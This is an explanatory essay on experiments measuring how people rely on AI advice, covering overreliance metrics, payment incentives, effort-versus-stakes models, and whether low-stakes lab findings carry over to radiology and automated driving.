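# What low-stakes experiments on reliance on AI can show about radiology and driving

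## What reliance experiments measure and what "high stakes" means

Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and human-factors engineering study reliance on AI, meaning what people do with an AI system's output when they still make the final decision or at least have a duty to supervise. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked a suspicious area, or a driver supervises a car that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself but may fail without warning. Both can follow the system when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right, and either mistake can kill someone. Yet much of the experimental evidence on such mistakes comes from short online tasks in which paid volunteers lose a few cents for a wrong answer. Probably only some of those findings hold in hospitals and on roads. Judging which ones do requires attention to what the experiments measure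 and what their participants stand to lose.

### A typical experiment

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people on the crowdwork platform Prolific to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could keep or change their own. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 reviews without feedback. They earned €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, so they could lose at most €1.92 by misjudging reviews. The AI was a real classifier with an accuracy of 86%, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

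The design is useful because participants give a first verdict before seeing any advice. If the AI's answer appeared from the start and a participant agreed with it, researchers couldn't tell whether the advice had changed anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure how well people tell good advice from bad, and 20 of them had participants judge, see the advice, and then judge again.

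Reliance is the behaviour of letting an AI's output determine one's decision or action. Trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues mention a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right and one's own judgment is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios to measure these. When the AI is right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of people's initially wrong answers that they correct. When the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of people's initially right answers that they keep.

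Suppose one participant works through ten cases. The numbers are invented.

| Case | First judgment | AI advice | Final judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | switches to the right answer |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | keeps the right answer |
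| 6 | right | wrong | right | keeps the right answer |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |
| 8 | right | right | right | agreement |
| 9 | right | right | right | agreement |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | agreement on a wrong answer |

RAIR uses cases 1 to 4. The participant switched in one of the four, so RAIR = 1/4 = 25%. RSR uses cases 5 to 7. The participant kept their own answer in two of the three, so RSR = 2/3, or about 67%. Cases 8 to 10 count toward neither ratio, because when the participant and the AI agree from the start, we can't tell whether the participant relied on the AI.

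Neither ratio alone shows how well someone used the AI's advice. Someone who copied the AI every time would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and would get six of the ten cases right. Someone who never changed an answer would have a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%, and would get five right. The participant in the table also ends with five right, the same number they started with, so the advice didn't improve their score. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both ratios and get nine right.

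Case 10 makes papers harder to compare because they count such cases differently. Under an older convention, used by ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis, every final answer that matches wrong advice counts as overreliance, whatever the person's first judgment was. By that count, the participant over-relied in two of four cases, or 50%. Counting only the cases where the participant gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one gives one in three. Published rates should therefore be compared only after checking their denominators. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without explanations and in 37.7% when it came with them. These figures alone don't show that they were more gullible than the people who judged hotel reviews.

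Participants who saw the AI's verdict without any explanation had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%. This means that when they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time if it was right and about 28% of the time if it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as evidence that participants could tell when the advice was wrong, but the two figures together suggest that participants kept their own answer about 70% of the time whether or not the AI was right. This is not very surprising, since their unaided accuracy was 55.50%, a little better than chance. A second group, which also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict, had a higher RAIR of 38.87% (p = 0.05) and a similar RSR of 69.45%, so these participants switched somewhat more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

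### Four things called "stakes"

Stakes are the consequences of a right or wrong decision, for the decision-maker or for others. The phrase "high stakes" covers at least four things that can vary independently.

One meaning of "high stakes" is that the person deciding has a lot to lose. A driver who fails to notice that the car is leaving its lane may be the one who dies. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient is harmed rather than the radiologist. Harm to others is therefore a separate matter, and a decision-maker may weigh it more or less heavily than harm to themselves.

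Stakes also depend on the probability of harm. Most glances away from the road cause no harm. A one-in-a-million chance of losing €1 million is an expected loss of €1, which is less than the €1.92 at risk in the hotel-review task. Few people would call the two situations alike, and people may not weigh risks by expected loss. But a terrible, very rare harm can influence moment-to-moment behaviour less than a small, certain fine.

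The last is the chance that someone will hold the decision-maker to account. A radiologist's signed report stays on file, and a colleague, a hospital or a court may later ask why it disagrees with the software. They may ask this even if no patient was harmed, as in a routine audit, and may never ask it when a patient was. Crowdworkers are anonymous and don't face such questions.

A task's subject matter does not guarantee any of the four. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), researchers taught 418 people in the UK the rule of thumb for spotting suspicious moles, then showed them an AI's predictions about skin cancer. No patient was at risk, and the participants had almost nothing to lose. They received £7.20, and the 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn £1.50 more, so even the bonus did not depend on identifying cancer correctly.

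Recruiting professionals does not solve this either. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), medical doctors on Prolific made diagnoses with advice from a simulated AI, for $2.00 plus ten cents per correct final decision. The bonus was also ten cents for lay participants in the study's non-medical task. The doctors could draw on their training (they were right 74% of the time unaided), but they weren't working in the circumstances in which they normally use it. The setting was also far enough from a clinic that the researchers excluded anyone whose first answers were close to chance, in case they had lied about their qualifications.

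Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed published experiments and classified their tasks as high-risk, low-risk or artificial. Tasks in law, medicine, finance and education mostly count as high-risk, while leisure tasks such as choosing music count as low-risk. Artificial tasks include prescribing medicine to aliens and guessing the number of jellybeans in a picture. Most of the studies were in high-stakes domains, but domain experts were seldom the participants. The classification is based on the consequences a decision would have in real life rather than its consequences for the participant. Someone paid a flat fee to predict whether a defendant will reoffend has about as little at stake as someone guessing the number of jellybeans. Lai and colleagues call the focus on high-stakes domains worrisome where participants and consequences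 do not match reality, and they warn that findings on reliance from low-risk settings may not carry over to high-risk ones.

### What participants stand to lose

Experiments usually create stakes with an incentive, a payment or penalty that depends on performance. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI assistance, 88 of which described pay. By the review's count, 47 studies combined base pay with a bonus, 41 mentioned only base pay, and five mentioned only a bonus. These add up to 93 rather than 88. The review also counts 83 studies with base pay, which implies that 36 rather than 41 mentioned only base pay. With either figure, at least four in ten of the studies that described pay did not report paying more for a right answer than for a wrong one.

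When researchers paid a bonus, it was usually small. One scheme that Kaur and colleagues quote added five cents per correctly labelled review to a base of $2.50. Another paid five cents for a correct prediction and deducted two cents for a wrong one. A more generous scheme paid $1.00 for taking part and $5.00 to anyone with accuracy above 65%. Researchers mostly chose these amounts by intuition and did not explain them. They gave a purpose for the incentive in 36 of the 97 papers, usually to make the experiment more realistic, and discussed how the pay might have affected the results in 12. Eight papers contain no mention of pay.

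Even a large bonus would supply only one of the four ingredients of high stakes, a loss to the decision-maker, and only a financial one. A crowdworker's error harms nobody else, the crowdworker doesn't have to explain the decision afterwards, and the loss is typically certain and immediate rather than remote. Raising the bonus from ten cents to ten dollars can show how the size of a payment affects reliance. Assuming that a risk to a patient's life or a driver's own would have the same effect requires separate evidence.

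The AI is often not real either. Researchers simulated it in seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis, and Lai and colleagues list eleven earlier papers in which the experimenters wrote the AI's advice themselves. The field calls this a "Wizard of Oz" design, though "sham AI" is a plainer name. Sham AI lets experimenters decide exactly when the advice is wrong, show every participant the same errors, and vary the AI's accuracy. But real systems err in patterns that an experienced user may learn, and invented errors may not resemble those of any real system. Lai and colleagues note that a realistic simulation is hard to make and that a poor one weakens the study's conclusions.

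### What a laboratory result can support

External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, tasks, measures and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists common threats to it, including convenience samples, short artificial tasks and conditions that differ radically from those of real use. All of these threats apply when generalizing from the hotel-review experiment to radiology. Its participants had no training in the task, and Lai and colleagues point out that people detect deception little better than chance, whereas radiologists have years of practice reading images. The participants also worked alone and never found out how well they had done.

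A less obvious obstacle is that RAIR and RSR require a record of the person's answer before they see the AI's advice. A driver gives no such answer before the car begins to steer, so researchers instead study takeovers, in which the driver returns to manual control, and how long they take. A radiologist also gives no initial answer if the software's marks appear as soon as the image opens. Stakes are therefore only one of several differences that can keep an experimental result from carrying over to driving or radiology.

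How much this matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. One clean experiment, with any participants and any task, can establish that a mechanism exists, for instance that people sometimes give up a correct judgment because a machine disagreed. A claim about the direction of an effect requires more. Saying that explanations make mistaken people more willing to accept good advice, in hospitals as well as on Prolific, assumes that nothing in the hospital cancels or reverses the effect. A claim about size or rate in the field, such as the share of wrong AI readings that radiologists will accept, requires the experiment to match the field in nearly everything, including the people, the mix of easy and hard cases, how often the AI errs, and the consequences. The 28% of cases in which the hotel-review participants gave in to wrong advice is therefore not an estimate for any radiology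 department, and would not be one even with a larger sample.

Douglas Mook's 1983 article in *American Psychologist* is still a good defence of artificial experiments. Mook argued that many of them are meant to test what a theory implies should happen in the laboratory, or to show what can happen even if it rarely does, rather than to predict real life. Artificiality can also strengthen a finding. If people kept following an AI after seeing it fail repeatedly, with ample time to check and nothing to distract them, the result would be more impressive because those conditions should have prevented it.

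This defence works well for claims about mechanisms, but not for studies that draw conclusions about real work, which is usually what reliance research is concerned with. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, motivate their measures with a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it because the AI was wrong. If the research is intended for hospitals and carmakers, it matters how often laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, and that is a factual question.

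Research in psychology partly answers whether laboratory results hold in the field. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) drew 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) that reported results separately for laboratory and field, or for less and more realistic conditions. With one outlier excluded, laboratory and field effects had a correlation of .71, where 1 would be a perfect match. The effect reversed direction between the laboratory and the field in 30 of the 215 comparisons included in that count, or 14%.

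The correlation between laboratory and field effects varied widely by subfield. In industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, it was .89, and only 2 of 71 effects reversed direction. In social psychology it was .53, and 21 of 80 reversed. Without the industrial-organizational results, the overall correlation falls to .55. Laboratory results were a fairly good guide to the direction of field effects but a rather poor guide to their size. The average effect was .17 on the correlation scale in both settings, but the differences between paired effects had a standard deviation of .18, as large as the average effect.

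In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell offered a possible reason for the gap between subfields. Researchers who study work tend to use realistic materials and duties in the laboratory, while social psychologists more often try to evoke the right feelings with unrelated materials. A test in which radiologists read real scans resembles the more reliable tradition, and one in which a sham AI advises crowdworkers resembles the less reliable one. This is only an analogy, though, because Mitchell's topics are ones such as leadership, aggression and performance ratings, and Mitchell advised judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

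Small laboratory effects also reversed more often in Mitchell's comparisons (22.7%) than medium (6.1%) or large ones (2.6%). On the same scale, the benefit of explanations in the hotel-review experiment is roughly .14, which is small. Mitchell's effects were averages over many studies, which removes much of the noise, so an effect of that size from a single experiment is presumably more likely to reverse.

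## Why stakes should change reliance: effort weighed against error

Checking an AI's answer takes far more time and concentration than accepting it. The simplest reason to expect stakes to change reliance is that people should be more willing to make that effort when a mistake would be more serious. Researchers have turned this idea into a formula, which implies that people rely less on a weak AI as errors become more serious, but also that they could sometimes behave much the same way in a hospital as in a ten-minute online task.

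### The acceptance threshold

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. They wanted to train AI systems that work well with such a person, and they fixed the reward for a correct decision at 1. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, let the reward vary and used the model to explain overreliance. Their version has five quantities:

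- γ (gamma) is what a correct decision earns.
- β (beta) is what a wrong decision costs.
- λ (lambda) is the effort of solving the case oneself, expressed in the same units as γ and β.
- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
- P_H is the probability that the person would be right after solving the case alone.

Someone who accepts the AI's answer earns γ with probability P_AI and loses β with probability 1 − P_AI. Someone who solves the case faces the same payoffs with their own accuracy, and pays λ whether or not the answer turns out to be right. The expected payoffs are therefore:

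Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

Solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ = P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

A rational person accepts when the first is at least as large as the second. The −β on each side cancels, and dividing what remains by γ + β gives the acceptance threshold:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong, so it represents the stakes. If solving the case took no effort, the person would accept only an AI at least as accurate as themselves. Because it does take effort, they will accept a less accurate AI, but the higher the stakes, the closer its accuracy must be to their own.

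Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time alone, the stakes are 6p, and solving a case costs 1p of effort. Then λ/(γ + β) is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, and the threshold is about 63%, so this person accepts an AI that is right 64% of the time. Solving the case would raise the chance of a correct answer by 16 points, which is worth 0.96p (16% of 6p), slightly less than the 1p of effort. Accepting the AI's answer is therefore not a misjudgment. Holstein and colleagues stress that people may defer to an AI they know to be worse than themselves because overriding it isn't worth the trouble.

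If we multiply the payoffs by 100, the stakes become £6 and the threshold rises to 79.8%. If we also multiply λ by 100, as a long queue of scans might, the threshold falls back to 63%. Effort here includes whatever else the person could have done with the time, so an extra five minutes on one scan counts as more effort when other patients are waiting. Holstein and colleagues name medical diagnosis as a field where heavy caseloads keep λ high. The threshold depends on the ratio of effort to stakes, and both are higher in a hospital than on Prolific.

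Higher stakes also don't change this rule when the AI is more accurate than the person. Someone who is right 80% of the time should accept the answers of an AI that is right 95% of the time, whether an error costs 6p or £6 million, and will therefore accept wrong answers in the other 5% of cases. High stakes remove the reason to defer to a less accurate AI, but they don't prevent the errors that come from deferring to a more accurate one.

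This is partly because the model leaves out checking. A radiologist can look at the area the software marked and decide whether to agree, instead of either accepting the software's answer or reading the scan from scratch. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models work in which a person looks for errors in the AI's output and finds more of them with more effort. Checking improves the result only when the AI is wrong. With £6 at stake and an AI that errs once in 100 cases, even perfect checking is worth only 6p per case.

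Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. This holds even with random spot checks. Under more complicated payment rules based on accuracy, the pay needed still grows without bound as p approaches zero, though possibly more slowly. They propose planting wrong AI outputs among the real ones and paying people for correcting them. Reliance experiments often include a high share of wrong AI outputs too, but for a different reason. In the hotel-review task of Schemmer and colleagues, 12 cents were at stake per review and the AI was wrong on half the reviews, so perfect checking would have been worth six cents per review. That is about as much as in the £6 example, although the stakes were roughly fifty times smaller.

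### Grave penalties that people rarely feel

The threshold is calculated as if every wrong decision were penalised, but outside the laboratory many are not. A missed tumour, for example, may be discovered years later at another hospital, or never.

A small extension illustrates what this could do to behaviour (it isn't part of the model by Holstein and colleagues). Suppose someone notices a wrong decision, and the penalty follows, only with probability q. The expected penalty is then qβ, and the threshold becomes:

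P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + qβ)

A £1,000 penalty that follows one error in 1,000 costs the same on average as a £1 penalty that follows every error. Suppose the person who is right 80% of the time spends 20p worth of effort on each case and gets no reward for correct decisions. The threshold for relying on the AI is then 79.98% accuracy if the £1,000 penalty follows every error, but 60% if it follows one error in 1,000. People who rarely experience the grave consequences of their errors may therefore behave much as they would in the laboratory.

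People who judge by experience may give the penalty even less weight. At these odds, someone who has made 100 errors still has about a 90% chance of never having been penalized, and might conclude that errors have no consequences. The few who have been penalized would probably become very careful.

The illustration includes only penalties that depend on someone noticing the error, which is a serious limitation. A radiologist who cares about patients has a reason to avoid missing a tumour even if nobody would ever find out, and a driver can fear a crash without having had one. These motives don't weaken as q falls, and the formula can't be used to estimate how far they make up for missing feedback.

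### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein and colleagues tested whether people's choices respond to payoffs as the model implies. They recruited 180 US residents on Prolific to identify the objects in 30 photographs distorted by visual noise, choosing from 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or go to a separate screen, without the AI's answer, and classify the photograph themselves. They had five minutes for all 30. The researchers expected an unaided classification to take about 20 seconds, which would leave time for only 15 photographs, so classifying one unaided meant giving up the chance to answer others.

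The 180 participants were split evenly between three payment schemes. The baseline group earned 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. The second group earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they chose to classify the image themselves. The third group also earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for correct unaided answers on images where the AI's confidence was low. Participants who answered wrongly received no reward but paid no penalty, so β was zero in cash terms.

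A bonus θ (theta) for correct unaided answers changes the threshold to P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β). A bonus of λ/P_H exactly offsets the effort. That bonus is 1.25p for the person in the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time and spends 1p of effort. The fixed bonus of 3p would be far too large for them, because they would expect 3.8p from classifying an image alone and only 3p from accepting an infallible AI's answer.

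The bonuses greatly reduced reliance, which the study measured as the share of images on which people accepted the AI's answer without trying to classify the image themselves. That share was 50.5% in the baseline group, 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. People offered the targeted bonus accepted the AI's answer on 10.1% of the images with a bonus and 45.2% of those without one.

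Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% in the baseline group, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report both changes as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, an ordinary t-test would give a t-value of around 0.5 for such a difference. The reported values are 5 and 6, apparently because of how the analysis weights participants. We think it is safer to conclude that the experiment found no clear change in overall accuracy. The most encouraging result was on images that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy was 57.3% with the targeted bonus and 49.9% without any bonus, though this difference is still only a quarter of a standard deviation.

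Many participants seem to have taken the bonus while copying the AI. They chose to classify an image and then gave the AI's answer 17.3% of the time in the baseline group, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 45.4% with the fixed one. Some of this must be honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they had chosen to "solve" images for the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. The timing also suggests copying. People with the fixed bonus completed about 27 images and claimed to have classified roughly 87% of them unaided. Classifying that many at 20 seconds each would have taken nearly eight minutes rather than five.

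The fall in reliance therefore overstates how much less people depended on the AI. It is also weak evidence about stakes, because the bonus rewarded independence and did not raise the penalty for error. A correct answer accepted from the AI earned half as much in the bonus groups as in the baseline group, whereas hospitals don't normally pay radiologists extra for reaching the same diagnosis without software. The experiment does show that a few pence can change whether people accept an AI's answer or say they have worked it out themselves.

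### Changing the effort and the reward

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) varied both sides of the trade-off more directly. Across five studies, 731 people on Prolific tried to work out which of four possible exits from a maze was the real one, usually with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers didn't tell them how accurate the AI was. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

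In a study of 340 people, participants followed more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which fits the model if larger mazes take more effort. Half the participants saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so they could check the suggestion by following the line. Showing the route made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, where finding the exit was hardest. A written version of the route ("left, up, right" and so on) did not help. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never followed a wrong suggestion.

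Another study varied the reward. Its 114 participants solved large mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied less when the reward was 50 cents, by an estimated 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). A drawn route, which made the answer easier to check, reduced over-reliance more, by an estimated 2.47. If these figures are log-odds, as their size suggests, the larger reward reduced the odds of following a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5, and the drawn route by a factor of about 12.

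This doesn't mean that money is a weak motive in general. One cent probably understates what participants had at stake in the low-reward half, since some enjoyed the mazes and most presumably wanted to do well. If getting a maze right was worth ten cents to them apart from the bonus, the larger bonus multiplied the stakes by about five rather than fifty. But each participant worked at both rates, which may have made the difference more noticeable than it would be in a job with steady pay.

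In the final study, 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate how much pay each person would give up for the easier task. People gave up about 19 credits, or just under two cents, more for a drawn route than for a written one. Effort and reward in such experiments are therefore similar in size, which is when small changes in either move the threshold most. The ratio of effort to reward for a radiologist or a driver can't be inferred from the maze studies.

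The published studies may also make the theory look better than it is. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier preregistered two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early when no large effect appeared, and they don't report the values. They suggest that the longer passages weren't harder, because people could skim them for key words. This is plausible, but the evidence still comes from the maze task, which they chose after another task had failed. They also describe the maze task as low-stakes and say that the findings may not generalize to decisions with serious consequences. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), adding stakes did not detectably change the effect of AI advice on accuracy.

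### Where the model fails

To use the threshold, people need to know P_AI, and often they don't. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) analyse workers who misjudge an AI's ability. Workers who overrate it put in too little effort, and over some range a more capable AI then makes the combined performance worse. Experience may not correct the mistake. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because of how they choose what to verify. Someone who accepts an answer without checking it usually doesn't find out whether it was right.

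People also misjudge P_H. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to classify statements as true or false with the help of AI predictions. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the model predicts, but this reduced the quality of their own information only slightly. They also gave the AI too little weight, which was a bigger problem. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information rather than to distrust of the AI. The wish to save effort can't explain this underreliance, because in the model it only pushes people toward accepting the AI's answer.

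Overconfidence could make higher stakes harmful. Suppose the person who is right 80% of the time believes the figure is 95%. With stakes of 6p and effort of 1p, their threshold is 78%, so they accept an AI that is right 90% of the time. With stakes of £6, the threshold rises to almost 95%, so they reject the same AI, work harder and are right 80% of the time instead of 90%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that whether higher stakes help or harm depends on how accurate people think they are.

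Higher stakes also don't help when effort cannot improve the answer. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Ho and others, which found that performance pay raises the quality of crowdwork only on tasks where trying harder helps. Detecting fake hotel reviews may not be such a task, since people did little better than chance at it unaided. If a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 60% of the time, no penalty for errors would justify rejecting the AI's answer. Similarly, a radiologist cannot find a tumour that is invisible on the scan by trying harder.

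A model that treats effort as all or nothing misses some of the effects advice can have. In the model in *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), a person sees the AI's advice and then decides how much more information to gather. If there are only two possible states, such as disease and no disease, advice never makes the final decision worse on average, provided the person reasons correctly. With three or more states, it can. In one example, a treatment helps severe cases, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms patients for whom it is unsuitable. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have led to better treatment. The doctor has still made the best choice given the effort the tests require, but the patient is worse off. In a related model, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) found that a machine's input can instead lead people to think harder,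 especially under time pressure.

All of these models assume that people choose how much effort to make, even if they do so without much reflection. But attention can also lapse without a choice. A driver whose mind wanders after an hour of uneventful automated driving has not weighed the effort of watching the road against the harm of a crash, and higher stakes may have no effect at that moment. Stakes could still matter earlier, when the driver decides whether to leave a phone within reach or to use the automation while tired.

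## What happened when experiments raised the pay for accuracy

If people check AI advice more carefully when more money is at stake, then paying more for right answers should reduce overreliance. Several researchers have tested this, with conflicting results. In some experiments, participants with more money at stake rejected wrong advice more often. In others, they spent longer on their decisions without doing any better, and in one small study they followed wrong advice more often. Part of the disagreement is probably noise. The rest seems to depend mostly on whether extra effort could improve participants' decisions.

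### More time without better decisions

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used the hotel-review task from Schemmer and colleagues. In 2025 they revised the paper and reported a larger experiment, with mostly opposite results.

For the 2024 version, they recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdwork platform. As in the original experiment, participants judged 16 reviews before and after seeing the AI's answer, without feedback, and the AI was wrong on half. The main experiment included 40 people on flat pay and 45 whose bonus shrank with each error. The bonus started at $1 and fell by 10 cents per error when stakes were low. It started at $2 and fell by 80 cents per error when stakes were high.

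High stakes raised RAIR, the rate at which mistaken participants accepted good advice (p = 0.008), but the effect was tiny. RSR, the rate at which participants kept right answers against bad advice, was no better than with flat pay, and accuracy stayed at 48–49%. The sample was also unusual, because the researchers rejected about three-quarters of the submissions. A third error would have used up the whole $2 bonus. If the bonus could not fall below zero, participants who suspected they were guessing had little reason to think the later reviews would affect their pay.

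In the 2025 version, 302 people on Prolific each judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three payment rules. The AI was again wrong on half the reviews. The baseline rule paid 50 cents per right answer. Another rule paid the same but deducted 80 cents per wrong answer, and the last paid 50 cents only for right answers given within 30 seconds. About a third of participants saw no explanations, a third saw the words that had influenced the AI's answer, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT was asked to justify whatever answer the AI had given, so it could defend either verdict on the same review.

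The threat of losing 80 cents mostly made things worse. RSR fell by 6% among participants without explanations and by 8% among those who read ChatGPT's explanations, whose RAIR also fell by 5%. Only the group with highlighted words improved, with a higher RAIR and the same RSR, but their RAIR did not rise above the baseline level of people without explanations. Participants spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, yet their accuracy hardly changed.

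No regression showed that payment significantly predicted RAIR or RSR. Haduong and Smith entered all three payment rules as a single "pressure" variable, which did not significantly predict RAIR (p = 0.078). The variable did predict lower RSR, but the time limit could explain this because it made participants rush and copy the AI more.

The two designs differ in ways that could matter. In the 2024 version, an error cost eight times as much under high stakes. In the 2025 version, the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer rose only from 50 cents to $1.30, and the researchers topped up the pay of anyone who would have earned less than $20 an hour. The larger sample is also less informative than its size suggests. Under each payment rule, a participant saw four reviews with right advice and four with wrong advice. Someone who is right about half the time unaided would have only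 about two cases that count toward RAIR and two toward RSR, so each score would usually be 0%, 50% or 100%. Shifts of five or six points in the average of such scores could easily be chance. Neither version is good evidence that more pay changes how well people use advice they can't evaluate.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) used a task that gives people more to examine. Participants on Prolific diagnosed invented creatures made of eight blocks from what Johnson called X-rays. They learned a list of symptoms in a tutorial, and a creature was ill if it had at least two of them. They diagnosed 40 creatures alone and then the same 40, in a different order, with an AI that was wrong on 12 of them.

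After exclusions, the low-stakes group had 24 people and the raised-stakes group had 28. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and saw a warning on the screen. They expected a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

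With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group (d = 0.44, a small to medium difference) but was no more accurate. They also over-relied more (r = 0.27), though Johnson had predicted they would over-rely less. This measure follows the older convention of including cases the participant had already misjudged alone. RSR, which excludes those cases, had a median of 33% in the raised-stakes group and 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.054). RAIR was similar in both groups (p = 0.51). Some changes of answer may also have been ordinary inconsistency rather than a response to the AI, because the unaided diagnoses came from a separate round.

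Even if the difference is real, money may not have caused it. The bonus, the accuracy target and the description of the disease all changed together, so any of them could have caused it. It's also unclear whether the raised-stakes group felt that more was at stake. Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5 (p = 0.69), so either the manipulation failed or the ratings were already too close to the maximum to show a difference.

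The accuracy targets may have reversed the financial stakes for some people. The description suggests that the bonus fell steadily to zero at 60% accuracy in the low-stakes group and at 75% in the raised-stakes group. If so, someone who copied every AI answer, and so got 70% right, would earn £1.00 in the low-stakes group, and one more right answer would add 25p. In the raised-stakes group they would earn nothing, and one more right answer would add nothing. A participant who expected to do about as well as the AI would therefore have had less reason to try in the group with the larger bonus.

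In the raised-stakes group, taking longer to decide seems to have made no difference to whether participants deferred to wrong advice, although Johnson describes them as deferring more the longer they deliberated. In the low-stakes group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time roughly tripled the odds that someone kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. In the raised-stakes group, the same increase multiplied those odds by 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1.

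A few dollars may be too little to make people think much harder. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested much larger sums, though without any AI advice. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi questions that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways. Students first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different type with one. For about half of them, the bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30). For the others, it was 13,000 shillings ($130), or 108% of the median participant's monthly income. Students earned the bonus if they correctly answered whichever of the two questions the researchers picked at random.

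The students with the larger bonus took 39% longer. The larger bonus also raised the share of right answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, from about 38% to 48%. In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

The large bonus did not clearly improve performance on any other type of question. One problem asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. It stated that 1% of women screened have breast cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. Among 1,000 women, about eight would have cancer and a positive result, while about 95 would have a positive result without cancer. The right answer is therefore 8/103, or about 7.8%. On this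 problem and a similar one about car accidents, 11% of answers came within five percentage points of the right figure with the small bonus and about 8% with the large one. Experimental economists and students who forecast the results had expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25% on average.

For the most abstract questions, the study rules out gains of more than three or four percentage points, but moderate gains of up to 14 or 18 points remain possible for versions with more familiar or intuitive wording. Even with a month's income at stake, though, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task.

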